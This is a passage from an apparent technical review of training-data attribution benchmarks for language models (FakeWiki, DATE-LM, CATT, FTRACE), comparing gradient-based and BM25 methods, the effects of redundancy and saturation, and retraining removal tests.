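All nine models in the study trained for three passes on the articles and these variants, which also served as candidates for the search. Only the questions were held out of training. Each fact therefore appeared in at least three documents, counting the one that disguises it, and each model trained on it at least nine times. The anti-documents appear to have been part of the same training text. If so, the models also trained on a false version of any fact that an anti-document changed instead of deleting.

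The scoring hides this redundancy because Li and colleagues' Recall@10 counts a search as successful if any valid version appears among the first ten documents. The Recall@N described earlier is stricter, since it requires all of a fact's sources. An anti-document ranked first also doesn't lower Recall@10, as long as a valid version is in the first ten. BGE, a general text-search model, found a valid version among the first ten for 43.1% of the plain questions put to Qwen3-8B, but ranked one first for only 12.5%.

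The best method was a scorer that Li and colleagues trained on answers paired with their source articles. On plain questions it reached 77.2%, averaged over the nine models, against 55.7% for the best of eleven text-search baselines. When they rewrote the questions as riddles, allegories and other indirect prompts, the figures fell to 17.7% and 12.0%. The baselines did not include BM25, the obvious check on whether the benchmark prevents word matching.

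In their main results, Li and colleagues don't report how many questions the models answered correctly. A search that uses the question can find the right article even if the model learned nothing, since the question often names the invented subject. Li and colleagues also didn't delete the articles and retrain the models. FakeWiki can therefore show that a method finds supporting text among close imitations, which is useful for an auditor, but not that the text caused the answer. They warn against reading a high rank as a causal claim.

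### DATE-LM plants a rule

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) retrained with planted false statements about real things. They started from short factual prompts with answers of one or two words. They picked 20 entities, and in half of the training examples where one of these was the answer, they replaced it with another entity, always the same one. One altered example gives Canada as the country of origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese. They did this to break the overlap in wording that lets BM25 do well.

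The training set contained 5,473 examples, including 3,000 unrelated ones. The remaining examples average about 124 per entity. About 62 of those carry the substitution, which is roughly the number of proponents per fact in the synthetic set of Akyürek and colleagues. Training made five passes over the data.

None of the 62 examples states the tested fact. For instance, one test question is where Pietro Ferrero died, and a model that has learned the substitution answers "Canada", although no training example places his death there. Jiao and colleagues label the examples as sources, but they are examples of a rule and so are indirect evidence for any particular answer. Their test uses planted facts, but it is not a single-source test.

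The smaller models barely learned the rule. Pythia-1B gave the substituted answer to 9.1% of the held-out questions and Llama-3.2-1B to 13.6%. Llama-3.1-8B gave it to 43.6%, compared with 1.9% when the training data contained no substitutions. Its share of true answers fell from 85.5% to 37.2%, so much of what it learned replaced true answers it could already give, whereas a fact about an invented function or person has no existing answer to replace.

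Jiao and colleagues tested attribution only on questions where the model gave the substituted answer five times out of five. For the largest model, BM25 found 31.3% of the labeled examples in its first fifty results. Grad Sim, which compares gradient directions, found 62.6%, and Rep Sim, which compares the model's internal representations of the texts, found 62.5%. A perfect ranking would have found about 81%, because there were 62 labeled examples and only fifty places.

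They then deleted the ten examples each method ranked highest for each entity and retrained. Llama-3.1-8B gave the substituted answer to 1.0% of the selected questions after Grad Sim's choices were deleted and to 20.2% after Rep Sim's were, even though the two methods had practically the same retrieval score.

Deleting BM25's ten examples, out of about 62, already cut the rate from 100% to 27.3%, though the toy model would predict hardly any change. The rule may need nearly all its examples to take hold, but the selection of questions could also explain much of the drop. Jiao and colleagues chose questions on which one trained model happened to give the substituted answer, so the rate starts at 100% by construction. Another model trained on exactly the same data might not give that answer to all of them.

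The results include no model retrained without deletions or with ten random deletions, so they don't show how much of the drop BM25's deletions caused. If a new model trained on all the data gave the substituted answer to only half of the selected questions, BM25's deletions would have lowered the rate from 50% to 27.3%, not from 100%.

Comparisons between methods are safer, because every method is tested on the same questions. But for Pythia-1B, at most about 25 questions were used, since 9.1% of about 275 qualified. The difference between the two best methods for that model, 12.4% and 12.7%, amounts to less than a tenth of one question.

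### Clean sources or learned facts

The table gives an estimate of how many times each model was trained on a planted fact, calculated as the number of documents multiplied by the number of passes. For DATE-LM it gives the number of examples of the rule instead, and for Heritage Pie it gives the number of documents at which detection became reliable.

| Experiment | Documents | Passes over each | Exposures | Sign of learning |
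|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyeon Chang and colleagues, once | 1 | 1 | 1 | Probability rises, then fades |
| The same, duplicates | 1 | 10 | 10 | Larger rise, faster fading |
| The same, paraphrases | 10 | 1 | 10 | Smaller rise, usually slower fading |
| Khalifa and colleagues | 1, in three sentence orders | 10 | 30 | 80.9% to 88.8% of answers correct |
| Li and colleagues | 3 or more | 3 | 9 or more | No accuracy in the main results |
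| Jiao and colleagues | About 62 | 5 | About 310 | 9.1% to 43.6% of answers follow the rule |
| Cui and colleagues | 256 | 1 | 256 | True statement stands out from false ones |

Models usually train on a single-source fact more than once. Only one fact in the table was shown to a model just once, and the resulting rise in its probability faded. BioCite, the only single-source design in which the model answered well, needed thirty exposures.

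To make a model learn a planted fact, an experimenter can repeat the document or restate the fact in other documents. Repetition keeps the fact tied to one known source, but it encourages the model to memorize the document's exact words and gives the document far more influence than an ordinary web page that the model sees once or twice. It may even make the source harder to find because of saturation.

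Restating the fact in several documents brings the experiment closer to ordinary learning but reduces each source's effect. The experimenter still knows all the sources, so a retrieval test remains possible, but a removal test has to delete them together. With three paraphrases, deleting one lowers the weight in the toy model by only 0.083, compared with 0.5 for a lone source, so a method's correct first choice looks unimportant when it is deleted alone.

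A test should report the model's accuracy on the invented facts before any attribution score. Yu and colleagues report this accuracy in their test, which varies the number of documents per invented fact from 1 to 50. If a test keeps only the facts that the model learned, it also needs a second model trained on the same data, with no documents removed, to show how many of those facts are learned again.

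With these checks in place, a planted fact with one source is a good minimum test. If a model has learned the fact and loses it when the document is removed, a method that can't find the document has failed, and redundant sources can't explain the failure. Success is harder to generalize. When only one document states a fact, that document both supports the answer and changes it when removed, so a method can pass by tracking either property. When hundreds of documents state the fact, a document can support the answer even though removing it alone may not change the answer.

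## The same invented facts stated in 1 to 50 documents

To separate a fact's origin from its number of sources, Yu and colleagues used only invented facts and varied how many documents state each one. Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, or CATT, consists of training sets in which each fact has $N$ source documents, with $N$ between 1 and 50. The sets are nested, so the 50 documents about a function include the 10 from a smaller set. If a method finds a fact's source at $N=1$ but misses its sources at $N=50$, the fact's invented origin can't explain the difference.

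### Functions and routing rules

CATT has two tasks. The simpler one, function bindings, uses facts such as "f7 returns v7". Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, wrote each document in one of seven genres, including a cheat sheet, an annotated unit test and a beginner's tutorial. Every document shows the function applied to four whole numbers, none between 1 and 100. The test questions, such as "The output of f7(67) is", use numbers from that range and wording that never appears in the documents, so a model can't answer by repeating a memorized sentence.

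Each routing rule sends one category of objects to either the Cedar queue or the Birch queue, depending on one of four yes-or-no properties. Luggage, for example, goes to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document lists eight worked cases and then states the rule. The questions ask about other combinations of properties and use new nouns, such as "valise" instead of "suitcase". Documents about the same rule vary less than documents about the same function, because they all contain the same eight cases in different orders. Yu and colleagues also requested only 28 wordings of each rule, so a set with $N=50$ has to reuse some wordings.

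They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on each set using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller number of added ones (130 million here). They trained three models on each set, differing only in the order of the training documents. The main experiments use 50 facts, so an attribution method has 50 documents to rank at $N=1$ and 2,500 at $N=50$. It ranks them for each of 200 questions, four per fact. A random ranking would have a Recall@N of 0.02 at every $N$, because one in fifty documents is about the right fact.

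### Recall falls for some methods and rises for others

The table gives Recall@N on function bindings. TRAK appears twice because its random projection can compress each gradient to more or fewer numbers. Grad-Dot is the plain dot product of the two gradients.

| Method | $N=1$ | $N=5$ | $N=10$ | $N=30$ | $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
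| TRAK, 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The narrower TRAK usually ranks the source first when there is only one, but it finds only 7% of the sources when there are fifty. BM25 finds them all because the name "f7" occurs in every document about that function and in no others.

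Yu and colleagues write that redundancy consistently degrades attribution, but their results don't quite support this. Of the fourteen gradient-based methods they tested on function bindings, five scored lower when a fact was stated in $N=50$ documents than when it was stated in one, and nine scored higher, including TracIn, which doubled from 0.11 to 0.22. The nine all started low, though, and none got above 0.41 at any $N$. A more accurate summary is that the methods that were good at finding a lone source became worse at finding many, and most of the others improved but still did poorly.

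On routing rules, EK-FAC was the best gradient-based method on average, but its recall was only 0.26 at $N=3$, 0.32 at $N=10$ and 0.12 at $N=50$. BM25 again scored 1.00 throughout.

Yu and colleagues also made a version of function bindings with one distractor for each document about a function. A distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(31) is v7", that copies the question's wording and gives the same answer but concerns a different function. At $N=1$, distractors lowered EK-FAC's score from 0.70 to 0.07 and that of the narrower TRAK from 0.88 to 0.01. Adding one distractor per source lowered EK-FAC's score more than adding 49 sources did. BM25 still found every source at $N=1$ and 89% of them at $N=50$.

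Ranking distractors first does look like a mistake, although one could argue that an attribution method is right to find a distractor, since it trains the model to continue "The output of" with v7 and so is indirect evidence for the answer. The models trained without distractors provide a rough check. They answered more questions correctly at every $N$ (100% against 90% at $N=50$, for instance), so the distractors as a group did not help the models answer.

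### Why a document's gradient can hide the fact

A language model predicts a document one token at a time, so the document's gradient is a sum of contributions from its tokens. For the methods that multiply gradients directly, the document's score is also a sum of token scores. Yu and colleagues found that the tokens stating the fact contributed very little to the document's score.

They trace this to the training loss. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, the ordinary cross-entropy loss on that token is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

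$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

They compare it with the negative log-odds, which sets the token's probability against the probability of everything else:

$$L_{\text{nlo}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \nabla L_{\text{nlo}}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

Comparing the two gradients gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{nlo}}$$

The gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is $1-p$ times as long. This factor is 0.5 for a token with $p=0.5$ and 0.01 for a token with $p=0.99$, so cross-entropy gives the second token a fiftieth of the weight of the first if they are otherwise alike. A model that has learned what f7 returns will predict v7 confidently, especially where it can copy the token from earlier in the same document. The tokens that state the fact therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient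 once the model has learned it, which is saturation at the level of single tokens.

Hammoudeh and Lowd described the same problem, which they called the low-loss penalty, for whole training examples in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022). They added 150 handwritten zeros, labeled as airplanes, to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. The trained networks classified every new zero as an airplane, yet no attribution method consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential images. The zeros often had a loss several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs. Methods that use earlier checkpoints did better, since some of those checkpoints came before the networks had learned the zeros.

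Their remedy was to scale every example's gradient to length one. This doesn't seem to be enough on text. A CATT baseline that compares only the directions of two documents' gradients had a recall of 0.13 at $N=50$ with cross-entropy and 1.00 with the log-odds loss. Rescaling a whole document's gradient doesn't change the relative weights of its tokens, and those weights are what obscure the fact.

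Averaging over the document makes the loss worse. Yu and colleagues call this dilution. As an invented example, suppose a document has 240 tokens. Ten state the fact, have $p=0.99$ and contribute 1 each to the log-odds score. The other 230 have $p=0.5$ and each contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. With log-odds, the fact adds 10 to the total and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.5. With cross-entropy, the fact adds only 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.76. If we kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the log-odds score would come almost entirely from the fact. The cross-entropy score would still be noise, because each token that states the fact would score 0.01 and the highest-scoring of the others would score about 0.1.

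The token scores fit this account. On function bindings, the answer token was among the ten highest-scoring positions 5 to 11 times as often as its share of the text would predict with log-odds, but only 0.2 to 1.3 times as often with cross-entropy. On routing rules, cross-entropy gave high scores to the item names, while log-odds gave them to "Cedar" or "Birch". In one case, switching from cross-entropy to log-odds moved a source document from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12.

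*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) found something similar in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own responses. The gradient of a whole response did not identify the responses that had taught the model a planted behavior. The gradient of the single token that triggered the behavior pointed in the right direction in all three training runs, but the strength of the match varied considerably.

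### Changing the loss and keeping ten tokens

To fix this, Yu and colleagues compute each document's token scores from the log-odds loss and average only the ten highest. They do not change the model and, for methods such as EK-FAC, they keep the original estimate of the Hessian. TRAK needs a different change. Park and colleagues already used log-odds in it so that they could treat the network as a logistic regression, but TRAK then multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens, which brings the factor back at the level of the document. Yu and colleagues remove that multiplication. The two versions of TRAK below have no token scores, so they still use the whole document.

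| Method after the change | Functions, $N=1$ | Functions, $N=50$ | With distractors, $N=50$ | Rules, $N=5$ | Rules, $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| EK-FAC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| TracIn, compressed layer by layer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| TrackStar | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
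| TRAK, 4,000 numbers | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Grad-Dot, previously among the worst methods, rises from 0.11 to 0.99 on function bindings at $N=50$. Nearly all of this gain comes from changing the loss. For one of the three models, changing only the loss raised Grad-Dot from 0.11 to 1.00, whereas keeping the ten highest tokens under cross-entropy raised it to 0.27. So without distractors, averaging over the whole document does little harm once the factor $1-p$ is removed.

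With distractors, both changes matter. For the same method at $N=50$, recall was 0.01 originally, 0.30 with token selection alone, 0.35 with the new loss alone and 1.00 with both. Token selection helps here partly because it corrects an effect of document length. Averaging divides a document's total by its number of tokens, which is about 12 for a distractor and 240 for a real source. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds scores instead of averaging them, Grad-Dot's mean recall over the five values of $N$ rose from 0.05 to 0.85 without token selection.

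The distractors also explain why TRAK fails at $N=1$. Its multiplier is smaller for documents that the model predicts well. The models had memorized the real sources, which got a multiplier of 0.007 to 0.009. They predicted the distractors less well, so those got 0.17 to 0.20, about twenty times as much, and a distractor came first for every question. Without the multiplier, the narrower TRAK's recall at $N=1$ rises from 0.01 to 0.85.

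The perfect scores on function bindings may mean less than they seem to, because counting how often v7 occurs in each document would also give perfect recall. It occurs several times in every document about f7, once in each distractor about g7 and nowhere else. The repaired scores depend heavily on the answer token, so they may be close to such a count. Counting would not work for routing rules, because "Cedar" and "Birch" appear in the documents about every rule, and the repaired scores are much lower there. The best at $N=50$ is 0.51, for SOURCE, a method that follows the model through several checkpoints.

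### How much of the loss comes from redundancy

EK-FAC on function bindings is the clearest case. Its recall falls from 0.70 to 0.45 as the number of sources grows from 1 to 50, while a different score computed from the same model and documents gives 1.00 at both $N=1$ and $N=50$. The gradients at $N=50$ must therefore still have contained enough information to identify all fifty sources.

Grad-Dot's larger improvement does not show that it recovered from a loss caused by redundancy, because its recall with one source per fact was already 0.01, no better than chance.

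Dilution explains why gradient-based scores are generally poor on CATT better than it explains why some of them get worse as sources are added. Dilution depends on how many of a document's tokens state the fact, and this hardly changes with $N$ because the documents are about equally long in every set.

The inverse Hessian is a plausible cause of that decline. It shrinks the direction that a fact's sources have in common, and the more sources there are, the more it shrinks it. This leaves mostly each document's distinctive wording, which helps little in recognizing the fact. All five scores that fell on function bindings correct for curvature in some way, but so do LoGra and SOURCE, which rose from low starting points, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

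The width of the projection also matters for TRAK. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) proves that, without regularization, a projection preserves influence between training gradients exactly only if it has at least as many dimensions as the rank of the curvature matrix. In large models, the rank is usually about the number of training documents. The narrower TRAK meets this condition even at $N=50$, with 4,000 dimensions for 2,500 documents. However, a question's gradient lies partly outside the span of the training gradients, and projecting that part adds an error that grows roughly as $\sqrt{r/m}$, where $r$ is the rank and $m$ is the width. For the narrower TRAK, $\sqrt{r/m}$ rises from 0.11 at $N=1$ to 0.79 at $N=50$.

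For the wider TRAK it is only 0.14 at $N=50$. If the projection were the whole problem, the wider version's recall with fifty sources should be about the same as the narrower version's with one, which is 0.88, but it is 0.51. This comparison is rough because the theoretical error also depends on constants and on the curvature itself. A version of TRAK that projects each layer separately does have token scores, and with both changes its recall at $N=50$ rises from 0.37 to 0.91. This suggests that the way TRAK combines tokens causes much of the remaining loss.

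Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that TRAK can get the exact order of training examples wrong and still separate the very influential ones from the rest. Their proof covers models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes CATT, but the benchmark shows a similar pattern. Averaged over $N$, the narrower TRAK ranks a randomly chosen source above a randomly chosen other document 80% of the time, although its recall is 0.36. A lone source is very influential and stands out. With fifty sources, each has a small effect, about 1,275 times smaller than a lone source's in the toy model, so there may be no very influential examples to separate from the rest.

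Leave-one-out effects would still rank the sources correctly if we could measure them exactly. Each document about f7 would have a tiny effect on the answer, and the other documents would have almost none. Redundancy makes these differences smaller, and an estimator's errors can then exceed them.

The log-odds score also removes some of the shrinkage needed to estimate the leave-one-out effect. Recall can't detect this because it depends only on the order of the documents.

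In a crude comparison using the nested sets, models trained on 5 documents per function and models trained on 50 both answered every question correctly. Leaving out 90% of the sources made no difference to accuracy, even though the repaired methods could identify all of them. But training made ten times as many passes over the remaining documents, which may have made up for the missing ones. The paper's only proper removal test uses real facts.

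### Fewer sources, more passes

All the models for function bindings without distractors trained for about 1,000 steps of ten documents. A larger set therefore gets fewer passes. With 50 facts, the number of passes over each document is

$$\frac{1000\times 10}{50\,N}=\frac{200}{N}$$

which gives 200 passes at $N=1$, 20 at $N=10$ and 4 at $N=50$. The model meets each fact in about 200 document readings in every case. As redundancy increases fiftyfold, repetition falls by the same factor, so any change in recall could come from either.

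This keeps the total exposure to each fact constant. If every document had got four passes, the models at $N=1$ would have been trained on each fact only four times and probably not learned it. But repeating one document affects a model differently from stating the same fact in several documents. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), Qwen3-4B learned twenty invented facts one after another. By the end, it answered 2.9% of the questions about the first nineteen facts correctly if it had trained on repeated statements, and 36.8% if it had trained on varied examples.

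In CATT, 200 training passes over 50 documents damaged the models considerably. Yu and colleagues measured the models' perplexity on a small sample of ordinary English, where higher perplexity means worse prediction. Perplexity was 5.9 for the original model, 13.4 after training with $N=50$, 44.0 after training with $N=1$, and 1,107 with $N=1$ and distractors. The models at $N=1$ also answered only 88.5% of the function questions correctly, compared with 100% at $N=5$ and above, so some of the single-source failures may involve facts that the model hadn't learned.

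Repetition probably explains why so many methods improved with $N$. The loss on the training documents was lowest at $N=1$ because the models had nearly memorized them, which made the factor $1-p$ especially small. At $N=50$ the models had memorized each document less thoroughly, so a cross-entropy gradient retained more of the fact. The single-source condition, which ought to be the easiest, therefore combines the least redundancy with the most saturation. Pretraining usually combines high redundancy with low saturation, since a well-known fact appears on many web pages and each page gets only one or two passes.

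The number of documents to rank also grows with $N$, but Recall@N helps offset this by counting proportionally more top places. For example, if the scores of sources and other documents follow two bell curves whose means are two standard deviations apart, recall is about 0.4 both at $N=1$ and for very large $N$. A larger set of documents can still change the scores themselves, as it does for TRAK's projection.

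Yu and colleagues also varied the number of facts and concluded that this matters less than redundancy or distractors. That holds for most methods, but not for EK-FAC. With ten documents per fact, its recall was 0.67 for 50 facts and 0.22 for 100, a larger drop than the one between $N=1$ and $N=50$. Doubling the facts doubled the documents to rank and halved the passes over each. A better test of redundancy would fix the number of passes, for example at 20 for both $N=10$ and $N=50$, and add unrelated documents to keep the sets the same size.

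The routing rules can't be used for a comparison with a single source, because with one document per rule the models chose the right queue 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yu and colleagues therefore start the comparison at $N=3$, where accuracy was 69%. It reached 96% at $N=50$. As $N$ grew, Grad-Dot's score stayed roughly level after the repair, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.80 at $N=3$ to 0.41. EK-FAC's decline can't be due to weaker learning, since the models learned the rules better as $N$ grew. It could be due to redundancy or to the shrinking number of passes.

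The benchmark is also limited because it stops at 50 documents per fact. Beyond about 50, more documents may add little to learning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and found a belief rate of 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Attribution does not level off in this way in the toy model, where each source's effect is 390 times smaller with 1,000 sources than with 50.

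Finding the sources also gets harder when they make up a smaller part of the data. In CATT without distractors, the sources of each fact make up one in fifty documents. If a fact had 1,000 sources among the 365 million passages of C4, they would make up fewer than three passages in a million. Even if a method ranked all 1,000 above 99.9% of the other passages, as many as 365,000 irrelevant passages could still come before them.

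## Removing labelled sources in the FTRACE benchmark

CATT gives full control over a fact's sources, but only because nobody had ever written about f7. Akyürek and colleagues built FTRACE to provide known sources for real facts as well. One half of the benchmark contains real facts and the other synthetic ones. In two experiments, researchers took 50 of the real facts, deleted every training example labelled as stating one of them, and retrained the model. Both times, the model still answered most of the questions correctly.

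### Two halves with many sources each

The real half, FTRACE-TREx, takes its training text from T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts annotated with the facts in each sentence. Each fact is a relation between two entities, such as that Kenneth Leighton plays the piano. Akyürek and colleagues blanked out one entity at a time to make about 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank training examples. The 31,479 questions come from LAMA, an older test of factual knowledge, and follow fixed templates for 41 relations. A fact's annotated proponents are the examples made from sentences annotated with that fact.

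The synthetic half, FTRACE-Synth, links 5,000 numbered entities through random facts that use 37 of the real relations. For example, one question is where "entity-3300" was written, and the answer is "entity-CMXCVII". Each entity has four names, two with Arabic numerals and two with Roman, and each relation has two wordings, so a question may share few words with its sources. Every training example states two facts, and each fact appears in multiple examples, paired with different facts.

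Real facts in FTRACE have 83 annotated proponents on average and synthetic facts have 62, so the planted facts are not single-source facts, and redundancy can't explain a large difference between the two halves of the benchmark. The published scores imply a higher number, about 124 sources per synthetic fact, because TracIn's ten highest-ranked examples were nearly all correct but made up only 8% of all proponents.

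The sources of a synthetic fact vary only in the names, the template and the accompanying fact, while those of a real fact come from sentences that people wrote for other purposes. But some of the 83 are versions of the same sentence.

### Retrieval scores and saturation

Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on each half and then tested TracIn, BM25 and an embedding method, which compares the model's internal representations of the question and the training example. They used only facts that the model seemed to have learned in fine-tuning, meaning that the right answer was not among its top three guesses beforehand and was its first guess afterward. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank. The last row is for a simple check that gives the same score to every example with the right answer.

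| Method | Real facts | Synthetic facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.877 |
| Embeddings | 0.643 | 0.996 |
| TracIn | 0.486 | 1.000 |
| Same answer | 0.145 | 0.365 |

TracIn's perfect score was easier to get because, to save computation, the methods ranked only a short list of candidates for each question. The list contained all the fact's labelled sources and at most 300 other examples. If 62 of about 360 candidates are sources, a random order already scores about 0.36. The gap between TracIn and BM25 is clearer in the first ten results, where 99.5% of TracIn's were sources, compared with 52.0% of BM25's.

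Newer methods have replaced this version of TracIn, so these 2022 results are mainly of historical interest, but the explanations Akyürek and colleagues gave for the difference still matter. One is that the real questions share names and phrases with their sources, which helps BM25. The other two are caveats about the benchmark. The labels don't cover indirect evidence for real facts, as Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge, and saturation can occur before fine-tuning starts if the model already knows the fact.

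Saturation is a serious problem for FTRACE-TREx because mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, so the model had already been trained on the text that the experimenters were "injecting". Selecting facts that the model initially got wrong helps only partly. Akyürek and colleagues say in a footnote that a right answer may be "close to the surface" without being the model's top prediction, in which case fine-tuning needs to contribute very little. They add that similar sentences in the pretraining data may spread a fact's influence over many examples, leaving a weak signal from each.

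The FTRACE evidence on saturation is mixed. For facts learned in fine-tuning, TracIn did better with gradients from pretraining checkpoints (0.624) than from fine-tuning checkpoints (0.486), as one would expect if the model had already learned much of the material in pretraining. But for facts the model had learned in pretraining, TracIn did better with fine-tuning checkpoints (0.642) than with pretraining checkpoints (0.545), although saturation during fine-tuning should have been worse for these facts.

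Akyürek and colleagues advise against comparing the two groups directly. The facts learned in pretraining had 2.5 times as many proponents, presumably because a model learns frequently mentioned facts first. In general, the natural facts with the most sources are also the most likely to be saturated, so a test on real text can't easily vary the number of sources without also changing saturation.

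The labels have problems too. In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to judge whether training texts support a fact, and examined some of the cases where its judgments differed from the labels. One sentence about a former governor of Taiwan Province was labelled as a source for the claim that "President of the Executive Yuan" is a legal term in Taiwan. A labelled source for the claim that Leighton played the piano says only that he wrote a prize-winning piece for the instrument. Chen and colleagues also found that BM25's scores fell considerably when they paraphrased the questions, and that TracIn tended to pick examples with the same missing word. For a question about the Comptroller of Maryland, TracIn's second-ranked example was a sentence listing the states where something occurs, with "Maryland" blanked out.

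### The first removal test

Park and colleagues ran TRAK on FTRACE-TREx with a smaller, 300-million-parameter version of mT5. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.42, against 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. To find out whether TRAK scored below BM25 because of a problem with TRAK or with the labels, they picked 50 facts that the model had got right only after fine-tuning and made three reduced training sets. The first left out the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact, the second left out BM25's top 500, and the third left out all the annotated proponents. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model eight times on each set and averaged the results.

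Removing the training examples that TRAK selected lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points, compared with 10 for BM25's selections and 12 for the annotated proponents. Park and colleagues concluded that TRAK's low retrieval score was an artifact of the benchmark, since TRAK had found the examples that mattered most for learning the facts.

The comparison with the labels was not quite fair because the removed sets differed in size. Because the lists for different facts overlapped, TRAK's set came to 17,914 examples and BM25's to 18,146, but there were only 10,780 annotated proponents. Removing TRAK's set may therefore have done more damage partly because it was larger.

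The baseline was a bigger problem. Park and colleagues chose questions that the original fine-tuned model answered correctly, so they measured every drop in accuracy from 100% instead of from the accuracy of new models trained on the full data. The later DATE-LM test had the same problem.

Jiao and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind, with 285 facts from FTRACE-TREx and ten proponents for each. BM25 again retrieved far more of the proponents than any gradient-based method. For Llama-3.1-8B, it found 86.6% of them in its first fifty results, while LESS, a method based on gradient similarity, found 3.6%. Yet the model answered 39.3% of the questions correctly when retrained without BM25's ten highest-ranked examples, and 29.3% when retrained without LESS's. The order was the same for the two smaller models.

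This experiment also lacked a model retrained on the full data, so only the differences between methods are informative. Some of the facts were probably not new to the models. One question describes an NBC sitcom that ran for eleven seasons from September 1993, and an eight-billion-parameter model could very likely identify it as *Frasier* without fine-tuning.

### The 2026 repetition

Yu and colleagues repeated the removal test in October 2026 and fixed both problems with the original. They fine-tuned the same small mT5 for 60,000 steps of 128 examples, about five passes over the data. Its accuracy on all the questions rose from 10.7% to 33.7%, and 8,437 facts changed from wrong to right. They excluded any of these that the model still got wrong halfway through training, then drew 50 of the rest at random.

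The 50 facts had 11,522 annotated proponents, or about 230 each. This is well above the benchmark's average of 83, perhaps because a small model learns a fact more easily when many examples state it. A few very common facts may also account for much of the total. The corpus has about three examples per sentence, so 230 examples might come from some 70 different sentences.

For each method, Yu and colleagues then deleted exactly 11,522 examples by cycling through the facts and removing the next example on each fact's list. They fine-tuned the pretrained model again on the remaining data, with eight random seeds for the gradient-based methods and three for BM25 and the annotated proponents. They also trained control models on the complete data with the same eight seeds.

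The controls answered between 80% and 92% of the 50 questions correctly, with an average of 86%, so they lost about seven answers on average without any deletion. The table gives the further drop in accuracy relative to the control with the same seed. The "log-odds" rows use the loss described in the previous section, which keeps confidently predicted words from losing their weight.

| How the deleted examples were chosen | Drop on the 50 facts, in points (± standard error) | Seeds | Share of annotated proponents deleted | Drop on other facts with the same relation |
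|---|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated proponents | 9 ± 3 | 3 | 100% | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 15 ± 5 | 3 | 76% | 2.4 |
| Grad-Dot, as published | 7 ± 3 | 8 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds, top ten tokens | 23 ± 2 | 8 | 18% | 7.7 |
| TRAK, as published | 8 ± 2 | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 ± 4 | 8 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 30 ± 2 | 8 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top ten tokens | 46 ± 3 | 8 | 28% | 13.9 |

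Deleting every annotated proponent lowered accuracy by 9 points. Deleting the same number of examples chosen by the best version of EK-FAC lowered it by 46 points, although those examples included only 28% of the proponents. Deleting only the first 2,000 examples on EK-FAC's lists, about 40 per fact, lowered accuracy by 20 points.

The figure for the annotated proponents is imprecise because it comes from only three seeds. The usual 95% interval runs from about −4 to 22 points, so deleting them may have had no effect. EK-FAC's interval, from eight seeds, is far higher, at about 39 to 53 points. BM25's 15 points can't be distinguished from the proponents' 9.

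The standard errors also cover only the variation between training runs. If we treat each fact as either lost or kept, a different sample of 50 facts could easily change a drop of 46 points by about 7 and a drop of 9 points by about 4. The gap between the two drops would still be wide.

The control models cast doubt on some of the 2023 results. After Park and colleagues deleted the proponents, their retrained models still answered 88% of the questions, slightly more than the 86% that Yu and colleagues' control models answered with nothing deleted. The two studies used different facts, but the drops of 12 points for the proponents and 10 for BM25 may well have been only the usual variation between runs. By the same reasoning, deleting TRAK's choices would account for only about 20 points of its 34-point drop, since the control models dropped 14 points without any deletion.

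Even 20 points is more than the 8 that Yu and colleagues found for TRAK as published. They list several differences that could explain the gap: they computed TRAK's scores from one model instead of averaging over ten, deleted fewer examples, and left the markers around each answer out of the loss. The averaging is a likely candidate, since Park and colleagues found in other experiments that TRAK improved substantially with more models. The 2026 test therefore reproduced the more surprising result, that deleting the annotated proponents does little, but not the large effect of the original TRAK score.

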